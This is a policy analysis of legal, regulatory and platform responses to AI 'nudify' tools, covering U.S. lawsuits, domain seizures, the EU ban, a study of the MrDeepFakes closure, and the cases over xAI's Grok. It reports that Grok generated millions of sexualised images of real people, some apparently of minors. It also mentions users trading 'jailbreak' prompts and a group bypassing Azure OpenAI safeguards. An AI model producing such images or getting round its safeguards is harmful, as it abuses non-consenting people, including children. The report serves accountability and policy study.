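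The same argument could apply to a nudify app that sells subscriptions through Apple's or Google's payment system. It would be strongest where selling the undressing service is itself illegal, as in Minnesota. Apple could reply that it sold a subscription to what looked like a photo editor, which would often be true when an app hides the feature. It could not say that about the eight apps Chiu named in July. A letter from a public official is therefore useful even if it contains no threat, because it establishes when the company knew what the apps did.

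Claims over advertising are harder to bring. The advertiser writes the ad, and a lawsuit that blames Meta for running it treats Meta as a publisher. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this problem by suing over a company's own promises, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit let users sue Meta for breaking its promises about scam ads. Chiu's letter cites Meta's statements that it reviews every ad and has "zero tolerance" for child exploitation. A court would still have to decide whether slogans like that are promises.

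The letter's main legal argument rests on a duty to report. Federal law requires an online service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse images to report them to a national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible. Chiu does not enforce that law, but he suggests that failing to report could also break California's law on unfair competition. Because a duty to report is different from a duty to remove, the argument avoids the question of publishing, and Section 230 should be less of an obstacle. But it works only for images of children, which most nudify ads don't contain.

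App stores may be most exposed to liability for their search suggestions. When the researchers typed part of "AI NSFW" in April, Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. No developer wrote that suggestion. Most courts treat search and ranking tools as part of publishing, but in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

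Web hosts are in the safest position of all, since they neither sell the service nor recommend it.

### The European Commission's requests

European law gives regulators a more direct route, because they don't need to find a victim or prove that a platform company published anything. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess how they help to spread illegal content and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. These services include Apple's and Google's app stores, Facebook and Instagram. The Act also lets the European Commission request information from them. In December 2026, the month the EU's ban on nudify tools began to apply, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta for information about such tools.

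The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. For Apple, 6% would be roughly $25 billion, hundreds of times the most both stores could have earned from the January apps. Any fine would surely be far smaller, and a request for information often leads to no fine. But a company that receives a request has to explain what it checks and how often, which neither store did when the Tech Transparency Project asked in April.

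### Whether removal lasts without a penalty

American politicians and campaigners have asked for more than removals. In May 2026 a coalition of 55 groups urged state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google (EPIC, 2026), and Sherman was still pressing them to do so in December. On 18 November three Democratic senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta, questioning the stores' ability to "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval" (U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). Apple disputed their claims, MacDailyNews reported the next day (*Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store*, 2026).

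The 2026 cases suggest that removal without a penalty lasts when the developer wants to keep selling something else. DreamFace and Collart had stopped producing nudes by the spring, and the threat of losing their place in the store was probably enough. People whose main product is a nudify tool can disguise the next app or buy the next ad under another name, so removal does not last against them. Stores and platforms have to keep searching for these tools, and outsiders currently do much of that searching for them.

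Cloudflare's figures also suggest that legal liability influences which services companies terminate. In the first half of 2025, it reported 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains. Federal criminal law covers child abuse images, and Section 230 is no defence to it. The difference may also arise because such images are easier to identify and almost nobody defends them. Still, it is hard to believe that Cloudflare had no customers it could reasonably have dropped in those six months.

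A penalty for every nudify app or ad that a platform lets through would probably do more harm than good. To avoid it, an app store could remove every image editor that might undress someone, just as itch.io hid all its adult games. The 135 apps in the October audit show how many ordinary products that could include. A penalty for accepting the same seller again after a specific warning would be much easier to comply with. At $1,000 for each ad from a domain or publisher that Indicator had already reported, Meta would have owed about $5.9 million for the 2026 ads. It could have avoided nearly all of that by checking new ads against a list of those domains and publishers.

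Such a rule needs someone to keep the list and a way for developers to challenge a mistake. It would also do little about a seller's first app, so the stores would still need to retest apps after approving them. It would be sensible to test the paid features of a sample of image apps each month with a synthetic photo, since many developers hide the undressing tool there.

More counts of listings can't show whether these measures protect people, and the October audit did not measure how many teenagers use the apps. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which the senators cite, 15% of American public high school students knew of an AI-made intimate image of someone at their school. Repeating the question every year, in countries with and without penalties for the stores, would be a better test.

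## What happened when sellers were sued, seized or banned

Since 2024, city lawyers, prosecutors, technology companies and lawmakers have acted directly against nudify sellers, whereas app stores, advertising platforms and web hosts can only put pressure on them from outside. These direct actions have closed a number of sites, and one owner agreed to pay $100,000. There is no good evidence yet that people make fewer nudified images as a result, and the most careful study of a closure found more activity on other sites afterwards.

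### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 nudify sites. According to TechSpot, the sites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued on behalf of the people of California under laws against sexual deepfakes, revenge pornography and child pornography, and under the state's unfair competition law. He asked the court to remove the sites, bar the owners from running similar ones and make them pay civil penalties.

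A lawsuit by a public official avoids two problems that held back private suits against mugshot sites. No victim has to come forward, and the lawyers get paid whether or not they collect damages. But the city still had to find the owners. The first complaint listed several defendants only as "Doe", the name American courts use for people the plaintiff can't yet identify. The city took until March 2025 to name some of the owners of the largest sites, including two Estonian companies.

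Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, was the first to settle. In May 2025 it agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The invented nudify site from the earlier examples, which makes $60,000 a month, would earn that much in under two months. The permanent ban probably matters more because it takes away future profit, as long as the owners don't reopen under another name.

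| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites offline or blocked in California | 10 | 11 |
| Defendants who had settled | 1 | 2 |
| Default judgments the city expected | Not stated | At least 3 |

Chiu told Mantzarlis that by February 2026 the suit covered 22 nudify tools, and that the city had served eight defendants and was still trying to reach another. Ten sites closed or became unreachable in California in the first ten months, but only one more did in the next eight. Most of the eleven did so without a court ruling. Some registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which keep the master lists of those names, had agreed to help the city take sites down.

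The remaining owners are harder to reach. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) when the suit began that Chiu faced "an uphill battle" because so many defendants were abroad. But she thought he might win by default if defendants never answered, and then get court orders that affect registrars. Those orders are the most promising part of the case for other cities, because a registrar that has refused to act voluntarily will usually obey a court, though a default judgment against an absent owner may never produce any money.

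Some sites may only have blocked visitors from California. If 3% of the invented site's customers live there, blocking them would reduce its monthly profit by only about $2,550. The city would have protected most Californians, unless someone in another state uploaded their picture, but the business would have carried on almost unchanged.

### Lawsuits by Meta and Microsoft

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a network of nudify sites that could turn one photo into a video of the person undressing. Meta wanted to stop the company from advertising on its platforms, because it kept coming back after Meta removed its ads. Over the previous year Indicator had seen the network use dozens of domains, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of separate ads. Many of the ads avoided nudity or showed it for only a few frames, so software that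 looks for sexual content often missed them.

The lawsuit had no immediate effect on the ads. While writing about it, Indicator's reporter quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify tools. Meta removed them after he reported them. In the autumn, Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, so suing one advertiser had evidently not deterred the others. Even if Meta had won completely, CrushAI could still have looked for customers elsewhere.

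In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of collecting stolen access keys to its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

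Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys without waiting for a judge because the group was selling access to Microsoft's own service. Most people pursuing nudify sellers don't have that advantage. A seller who runs an open-weight model on a rented server doesn't need the model's maker. According to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, at least two of the largest nudify sites send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

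### What the Take It Down Act punishes

The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the main American law on sexual deepfakes, makes it a federal crime to publish a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. The ban applies only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the person who posts it intends or causes harm. The Act also covers genuine intimate pictures and has separate rules for images of children.

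This wording probably leaves out most of what a nudify site does. A user uploads a photo, and the site returns a nude version to him alone. If he posts it in a group chat, he may have committed the crime, but the seller has only made the picture. Prosecutors could accuse the seller of helping him publish it, but would have to show that the seller meant to help. A site with a public gallery of its users' results would be much easier to prosecute.

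The first person convicted under the Act was a user, James Strahler, whom a court sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. According to Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and others made with AI. His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum for publishing an image of an adult is two years, so his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence, and other users have little reason to expect 15 years for posting one picture.

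The Act's other main rule is that a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way to receive requests. The rule helps most on large social networks, which have a reputation to protect and staff to handle requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three sites where users share sexual deepfakes. One, which they call Website A, had no formal way to request removal, and its domain and hosting records pointed to Belize. Another was 4chan, where posts disappear within days, so an image may already be gone, and users may have copied it, before a request takes effect.

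Minnesota's law of May 2026 covers nudify tools, but lawmakers may have written it too broadly to survive in court. Techdirt objects that the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the law applies even to images made with consent. A photo editor that put a willing customer into a swimsuit might violate it. In September 2026 a judge ruled against Elon Musk's challenge to the law, partly because he had waited almost three months to sue. That reasoning seems to leave open whether the law is constitutional.

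### Seized domains

Prosecutors can take a site offline without arresting anyone. If they show a judge that a domain is probably being used for a crime, the judge can issue a warrant that lets them redirect visitors to a police notice. In June 2026 the Justice Department used this process to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first seizure under the Take It Down Act. The department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes hundreds of thousands of forged images and videos, which users could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation".

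Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and the Americans shared evidence with the French. French police then arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, accused of being an administrator, and seized cryptocurrency. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports the French investigators' figures: the site showed 14,000 people, had 200,000 user accounts and drew 4 million views a month. This was a better result than a seizure alone because someone who is under arrest and has lost his money can't easily open another site.

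The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more domains in September under a court order. The sites showed about 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). Bragg relied on New York's 2023 law against sexually explicit deepfakes and said his office could act against any such site "accessible from Manhattan". That would let one local prosecutor reach almost every site on the internet, provided that a registry obeys the court. But he would not say whether arrests would follow, according to Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026), and if the owners are free and unidentified, they can start again.

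In October the FBI and French police seized two NudeLeaksTeens sites, which sold hacked intimate images of more than 17,000 women and girls. The images were real rather than AI-generated (Markovic, 2026, *Authorities seize sites selling hacked, stolen intimate images of 17,000 women*).

These actions do not amount to a campaign against nudify tools. CFAKE published finished images, which the Take It Down Act forbids. The Manhattan sites are less clear, because Greig says they let users make the images, while Cole describes them as hosting the images. A federal prosecutor seeking to seize the domain of a site that only makes nude images from photos, without publishing them, would have to explain to a judge which federal crime the site's operators had committed. If the site undresses children, the prosecutor could cite the laws on child sexual abuse images.

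### The European ban

The EU banned the tools from 2 December 2026 by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers anyone who sells, puts into service or uses an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It must also be for that particular image, so a woman who lets a friend photograph her in a bikini has not agreed to a nude version. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

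The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots that people can use to undress someone, but their providers can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The test is whether a tool will undress a real person who has not agreed, which avoids the app stores' problem of deciding whether a photo editor is "really" a nudify tool.

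Open-weight models were the hardest case. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding developers liable for every misuse by strangers would harm free research and benefit large companies. Under the compromise described in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This makes a nudify seller responsible when he adapts a free model for his site. It should also cover someone who removes the safeguards and posts the altered model for others to download, though he may be just as hard to find as a seller. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is probably a matter for national criminal law.

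Each member state enforces the ban through its own market regulator, and the European Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's regulator is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. The regulators started without final guidelines for the ban, and the Commission's consultation on a draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

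The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. The fine is therefore a serious threat to a large AI company but much less of one to a typical nudify seller. The invented site takes in $1.2 million a year, so its maximum fine would be $84,000, or about six weeks' profit. Regulators can also order a seller to withdraw the product, and an order that registrars and hosts have to carry out would hurt the seller far more than the fine.

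Proving a breach is harder than it looks. For his December article, Mantzarlis tested ten nudify sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid abusing a real one. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable real people, so a seller could say the test doesn't show how his site treats them. The sites' main safeguard seems to be a box that users tick to say they have consent.

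Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process photos, or legally protecting testers who use real photos donated by volunteers. The second idea would cost little and should work. A tester would upload a volunteer's photo and tick the consent box without showing any proof. If the site returned a nude picture, it would plainly have made no attempt to check. The guidelines could also state that a tick box is not an adequate safeguard, since it doesn't stop anybody.

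Britain has chosen criminal law. In January 2026 the government said it would use the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make it a crime to supply tools designed to create nonconsensual intimate images. The bill already covered AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A test based on what a tool is designed for suits dedicated nudify sites but could miss a general chatbot with weak safeguards, which the EU's test would cover.

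Prison can also deter judgment-proof sellers. British police may be able to reach a few of them, such as whoever runs the busy site with a company address in Norwich.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

Closing a site reduces abuse only if its users don't continue elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this with the closure of MrDeepFakes. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had said he would sign. A week later MrDeepFakes lost its service provider and shut down. The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, covering almost six months before the two events and about five months after.

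A site may grow for reasons unrelated to the law or the closure, so the researchers compared each site's deepfake posts with an estimate of how many it would have had if neither had happened. They built the estimate from the site's other sections, using a method called synthetic control. Website A, for example, had one section for deepfakes and about 30 for other pornography, such as material copied from OnlyFans. The researchers assumed that the law and the closure would hardly affect the other sections.

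The estimate for week t is a weighted average:

estimated posts(t) = w₁ × posts in section 1(t) + w₂ × posts in section 2(t) + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The software chooses the weights that make the average follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events, then keeps them fixed. The effect is the actual number of posts minus the estimate. If the estimate for a week in July is 1,100 posts and users write 1,800, the effect for that week is 700.

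Some gap would appear by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, pretending that the law and the closure had been aimed at it. They then compared how much worse each estimate fitted after the events than before. If the deepfake section's fit worsened the most out of 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank among sections tested | Probability by chance |
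|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 4% |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 2% |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 54% |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 10% |

Over the 23 weeks after the vote, Website A's deepfake section had about 17,000 more posts than expected, which was more than a fifth of all its posts during the study. Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and Website B's AI section gained 11 more a week. Deepfake posting did not show a statistically clear fall anywhere. The 4chan comparison covered only ten boards, so the test could not show significance beyond the 10% level.

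They also read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% were requests for deepfakes. The people in the photos were often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. *It Takes a Forum* used software to label 4chan requests and found far more about celebrities than about private individuals. The two studies looked at different threads, and software may miss a request that doesn't give a name, so reading the posts by hand is more reliable here. The hand-read posts also show that some users go to free forums for pictures of people they know, which makes it less likely that they would give up if the paid sites closed.

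### Two events treated as one

The law and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects, which could easily have been in opposite directions. For example, if the closure sent 1,000 extra posts a week to Website A while fear of the law removed 263, the study would still have found a gain of 737. The Act may therefore have deterred some people even though posts increased.

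The study also tested only the prospect of enforcement under the Act. Users who expected no enforcement in the summer of 2025 were right. The president signed the Act in May 2025, but platforms had another year to comply with the removal rule, and the first domain seizure came in June 2026, nine months after the data end.

The timing on Website A raises a bigger doubt. Posts in its deepfake section began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. MrDeepFakes was still open then, so its closure can't have started the growth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the law, or reacting to the British Online Safety Act, which set a deadline for sites on 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week.

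The increase in posting could have started because image generators improved quickly during 2025, which would have increased posting in a deepfake section but not in one for OnlyFans videos. Synthetic control removes changes that affect the whole site, but not a change that affects only deepfakes. There is a similar problem with 4chan, which was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, so the board's recovery overlapped with both events.

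The size of the increase also suggests that users who moved from MrDeepFakes could explain part of it but probably not most, unless many people who used to watch there began to post elsewhere. MrDeepFakes had about 48,700 posts from 1,880 contributors in its seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also had about 2,560 extra contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes, although that count includes old members returning after two months away.

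The study is therefore strong evidence that a famous closure and a new law did not reduce deepfake posting on the remaining sites, and weaker evidence that they increased it. This fits earlier cases. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. Two large American sex advertising websites also closed that year, soon after Congress passed a law against them, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found more advertisements and visitors on foreign sites within months.

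None of the three sites in the study is a nudify seller, and much of their material is free. Closing a paid site removes its software, whereas closing MrDeepFakes mostly removed a place to post. The June 2026 seizure of CFAKE would be a cleaner test of closure, because the Take It Down Act was already in force and no new law passed that week. Researchers could apply the same method to the same three sites to see whether their deepfake sections grew again.

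### Visits to nudify sites

Web traffic is the only public measure of nudify sellers over time. Clothoff's visits had more than doubled by October 2025, four months after San Francisco announced that ten large sites had gone offline. Total traffic to the ten sites that Indicator tracked, including Clothoff, had risen by only 4% in six months, so the other nine together probably lost about 7%. Some of their customers may have switched to Clothoff, as one would expect when enforcement affects only some sellers. But Indicator counted only Clothoff's main domain, and the site may have moved visitors there from its other addresses.

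Comparing counts from different dates is much riskier.

| Sites counted | Period | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 sites San Francisco sued | January to June 2024 | 33 million |
| Ten leading sites tracked by Indicator | October 2025 | 10 million |
| The ten busiest in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey | December 2025 to February 2026 | 54 million |
| The largest sites in Indicator's check of the EU ban | October 2026 | 38 million |

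These figures come from lists of different sites, and a single very popular site can change the total by millions. The only safe comparisons follow one list through time, such as Indicator's 4%. Read as a single series, the figures would mean that the San Francisco lawsuit removed two-thirds of the traffic and that traffic then grew fivefold within a few months, and neither is likely.

On the morning the EU ban began, Mantzarlis and a colleague found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy. This is very weak evidence about whether the ban will work, because no regulator could have investigated a site and ordered it to close that same morning. A site that opens may also still refuse to process a European's photo, although the test with the fictional woman gives no reason to think so. The finding does show that most of the big sellers had not withdrawn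 in advance to avoid the risk, even though the amendment had given them since July to prepare.

Sellers could leave the EU without losing much money. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their total. If European visitors spend as much as others, the invented site would still make about $46,000 a month after blocking all of them, $14,000 less than before. A seller would therefore have a reason to block the EU only if he thought a regulator was likely to come after him. Blocking it would better protect Europeans, but his business would survive.

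The October figure is at least a usable baseline. Counting EU visits to the same sites every month, and adding any new site that enters the top ten without dropping the old ones, should reveal any fall after the first enforcement orders. Visits from Switzerland and the United States would serve as a comparison. Europeans who use a VPN, which routes their connection through another country, will be counted in that country, so a fall in Germany matched by a sudden rise in Switzerland would mean that the customers were still visiting the sites.

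## When the seller is a large AI company

Most nudify sellers are hard to find and have little money that a court could reach, but neither is true of xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. Around New Year 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised pictures, some of which appeared to show children. xAI and the social network X both belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in 2026. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, though many of the lawsuits against it use the old name.

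### What people did with Grok

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image editing to all users. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, for free, to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. Unlike the victims of a nudify site, Grok's victims could see the pictures under their own posts.

Two outside counts give an idea of the scale. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times count of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million (200,000 a day). *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a separate estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 273,000 a day. Some 23,000 of those appeared to show children, or about one every 41 seconds.

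The two counts are fairly close, but "sexualised" is a wider category than "nude", and neither count is the number of victims. Sherman writes that an estimated 3.5 million people were sexualised without consent, but that figure probably counts images rather than people, since users could make dozens of pictures of the same woman.

On 9 January 2026 the company put a paywall on Grok's image replies on X, but not on Grok's website and app. This probably deterred some users, because subscribers have to give payment details that the police could trace. On 14 January it announced further safeguards meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

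The attorneys general who wrote to xAI that month accepted that the early measures seemed to have reduced the number of images. Later evidence is weaker. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 33,000 posts asking Grok for such edits in February and 15,000 in March, but it stopped monitoring in March. If its count covers fewer than 13 days of that month, the daily rate did not fall. The count also doesn't show how many images Grok produced, because Grok may have refused many requests and answered others with several pictures. Nobody outside the company can count the requests that people made privately in the app.

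### The case brought by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI company (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). Both states rely on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving the public.

In its first claim, Virginia alleges that X made misleading statements in January about the new safeguards, while users could still make the pictures through the app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a chatbot's limits, and that the companies were slow to respond. On this theory, the state has to prove that the companies promised protection they did not provide, but not that making the pictures was unlawful.

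Virginia also claims that the weak safeguards were a business decision. According to the state, most large AI developers built their products to refuse sexualised images, and Musk's companies removed those protections to win users for a product that trailed its rivals. The state quotes Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. xAI also advertised a "spicy mode". Virginia says the January paywall merely made the images profitable. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) makes the same accusation, calling the missing protections "a feature, not a bug". Thirty-five attorneys general had used that phrase in a January letter to xAI, according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the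 law firm Kelley Drye.

Motive matters because Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who make such pictures should be prosecuted. That defence is much weaker if the companies chose weak safeguards in order to grow.

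The number of violations may matter even more than the motive. A dozen misleading statements would cost $30,000 if a court counts each statement as one violation, while misleading a million Virginians on X would cost $2.5 billion if it counts each person misled. Virginia has left the number of violations to be decided at trial. It is also asking the court to stop further violations and to make the companies give up what they earned from the violations.

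The consumer-protection theory has two weaknesses. xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots reject, so it can argue that nobody expected a cautious product. And many of the women in the pictures never used Grok, so a law that protects its customers is a poor fit for their injury. Any penalty would normally go to the state. Still, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Baltimore sued on similar grounds in March, claiming that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. States can also win very large sums from companies able to pay. Sherman notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a group of state attorneys general in a different case.

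### Private suits and foreign regulators

People who sue xAI know who the defendant is, but they have spent much of the first year arguing about where to hold the case and whether they have to give their names. The main class action began in San José, California, on 23 January. It claims that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for sexual deepfakes, Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reported. xAI sought the women's names, but in July the judge let them stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reported. In September the court also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

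Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, had less success. She says Grok kept making sexual pictures of her after she told it she did not consent, and that it undressed her in a photo taken when she was 14. CNN reported that xAI sued her in turn for $75,000, arguing that she had accepted terms of service that send all disputes to courts in Tarrant County, Texas. In July a federal judge in New York refused to delay moving what appears to be her case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). Terms of service should be less of an obstacle for someone who has never had an account.

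Three teenagers in Tennessee, families in Arkansas with daughters under 15, and a British lawmaker who had criticised Musk have also sued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists the Arkansas and British suits in a court brief. None of these cases has yet led to a damages award that would show how much such a picture costs the company that made it.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, the EU opened an investigation on 26 January, and Canada and Japan also made inquiries. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that California and Britain were still investigating in April and that Musk had ignored a summons in France. In the prospectus it had to give investors before selling shares, SpaceX listed the accusations as a risk and mentioned "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

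The Digital Services Act's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would be about $190 million if the Commission counts only SpaceX's AI division and $1.1 billion if it counts all of SpaceX. Britain's 10% maximum would be about $320 million or $1.9 billion, respectively. All four amounts are far above the $84,000 that the EU could take from the invented nudify site under its new ban on these tools.

### Whether Section 230 covers a picture that Grok makes

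Section 230 protects online services only for content that other people provide. When Congress passed it in 1996, it was usually easy to tell who had written a message. It is much less clear who the author of a picture is when a user uploads a photo and types a request, and a company's model draws the result. Swift (2026) wrote in January, in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, that it was far from certain that Grok would be the case to settle this. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, saw the Tennessee teenagers' suit as a possible test.

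A company in xAI's position can argue that the user is the author. He chose the victim, supplied her photo and asked for the nudity, and the software followed his instructions as a photo editor would. Roommate.com kept its protection for its open text box, and the box where people type requests to Grok is just as open. The company can also argue that if everything a chatbot produces counts as the company's own speech, it could be sued over any sentence a user coaxes out of the chatbot, and would probably refuse many harmless requests to be safe.

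The opposite argument, which also applies to a nudify seller, is that the user supplies the photo but the company's model adds the nudity. Roommate.com's text box displayed what a subscriber had typed, whereas Grok posts an image that did not exist before. Plaintiffs also need to show only that the company had a share in creating the picture, even if the user did too. This seems to me the stronger argument for images, though it is weaker when a chatbot merely repeats or summarises a web page.

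The nearest ruling so far is Bouck v. Meta, which a federal court in northern California decided in March 2026. The plaintiffs sued over scam advertisements, some of which were written with help from Meta's own AI tools, which let an advertiser ask for many versions of an ad and pick one. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, explain that the court accepted the plaintiffs' theory that any text or images the algorithm selected by itself, with only "inspiration from the scammers", could be Meta's creation. They call this unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. But the court was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed the allegations were true, and the ruling does not bind other judges (Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026)).

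Bouck may also help xAI in some cases, because the ruling concerned material that the scammers had not explicitly asked for, and most people who used Grok to undress a woman asked for exactly that. The ruling applies more directly where Grok went beyond the request, for example if a user asked for a party dress and "spicy mode" returned a nude. Plaintiffs in other Grok cases would need the broader argument that the company provides the picture even when the user describes it.

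Some suits are designed to avoid the Section 230 question. Virginia is suing over the companies' own statements. St. Clair argues that Grok is a defective product and that her claim therefore concerns its design, not the publication of a message. Federal prosecutors could ignore Section 230. The Take It Down Act's ban on publishing forgeries fits Grok better than it fits a private nudify site, because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X. But prosecutors would have to prove that the company knowingly published a picture, which is difficult when software answers hundreds of thousands of requests a day.

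### Why xAI would change Grok and not close it

The pictures were worth almost nothing to SpaceX in direct sales. Nudify sites charge an average of 31 cents per image on their cheapest plans, and at that price 3 million images would sell for about $930,000. SpaceX takes in that much about every 16 minutes, based on the revenue of $7.81 billion that Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives for the spring quarter of 2026. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the company's revenue comes from the satellite internet service Starlink and that its AI division was losing money. Tunguz, an investor, puts the division's revenue at $3.2 billion. Nobody has worked out how much of that came from sexualised images, and Grok's share of the app-store revenue in the October audit is also unknown.

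A court or a bank therefore has hardly any profit to take away. If Virginia is right about the motive, the company tolerated the pictures because they brought attention and new users. For liability to work, it has to cost the company more than that growth is worth.

Suppose an image tool earns a large company $200 million a year after costs. A filter that stops 90% of sexualised edits of real people would cost $24 million a year, including lost customers and lawful edits it wrongly refuses. The company can do nothing, install the filter or withdraw the tool. If it does nothing, its earnings depend on the damages it expects to pay each year.

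| Choice | No damages | $100 million expected | $2 billion expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $200 million | $100 million | Loss of $1.8 billion |
| Install the filter | $176 million | $166 million | Loss of $24 million |
| Withdraw the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

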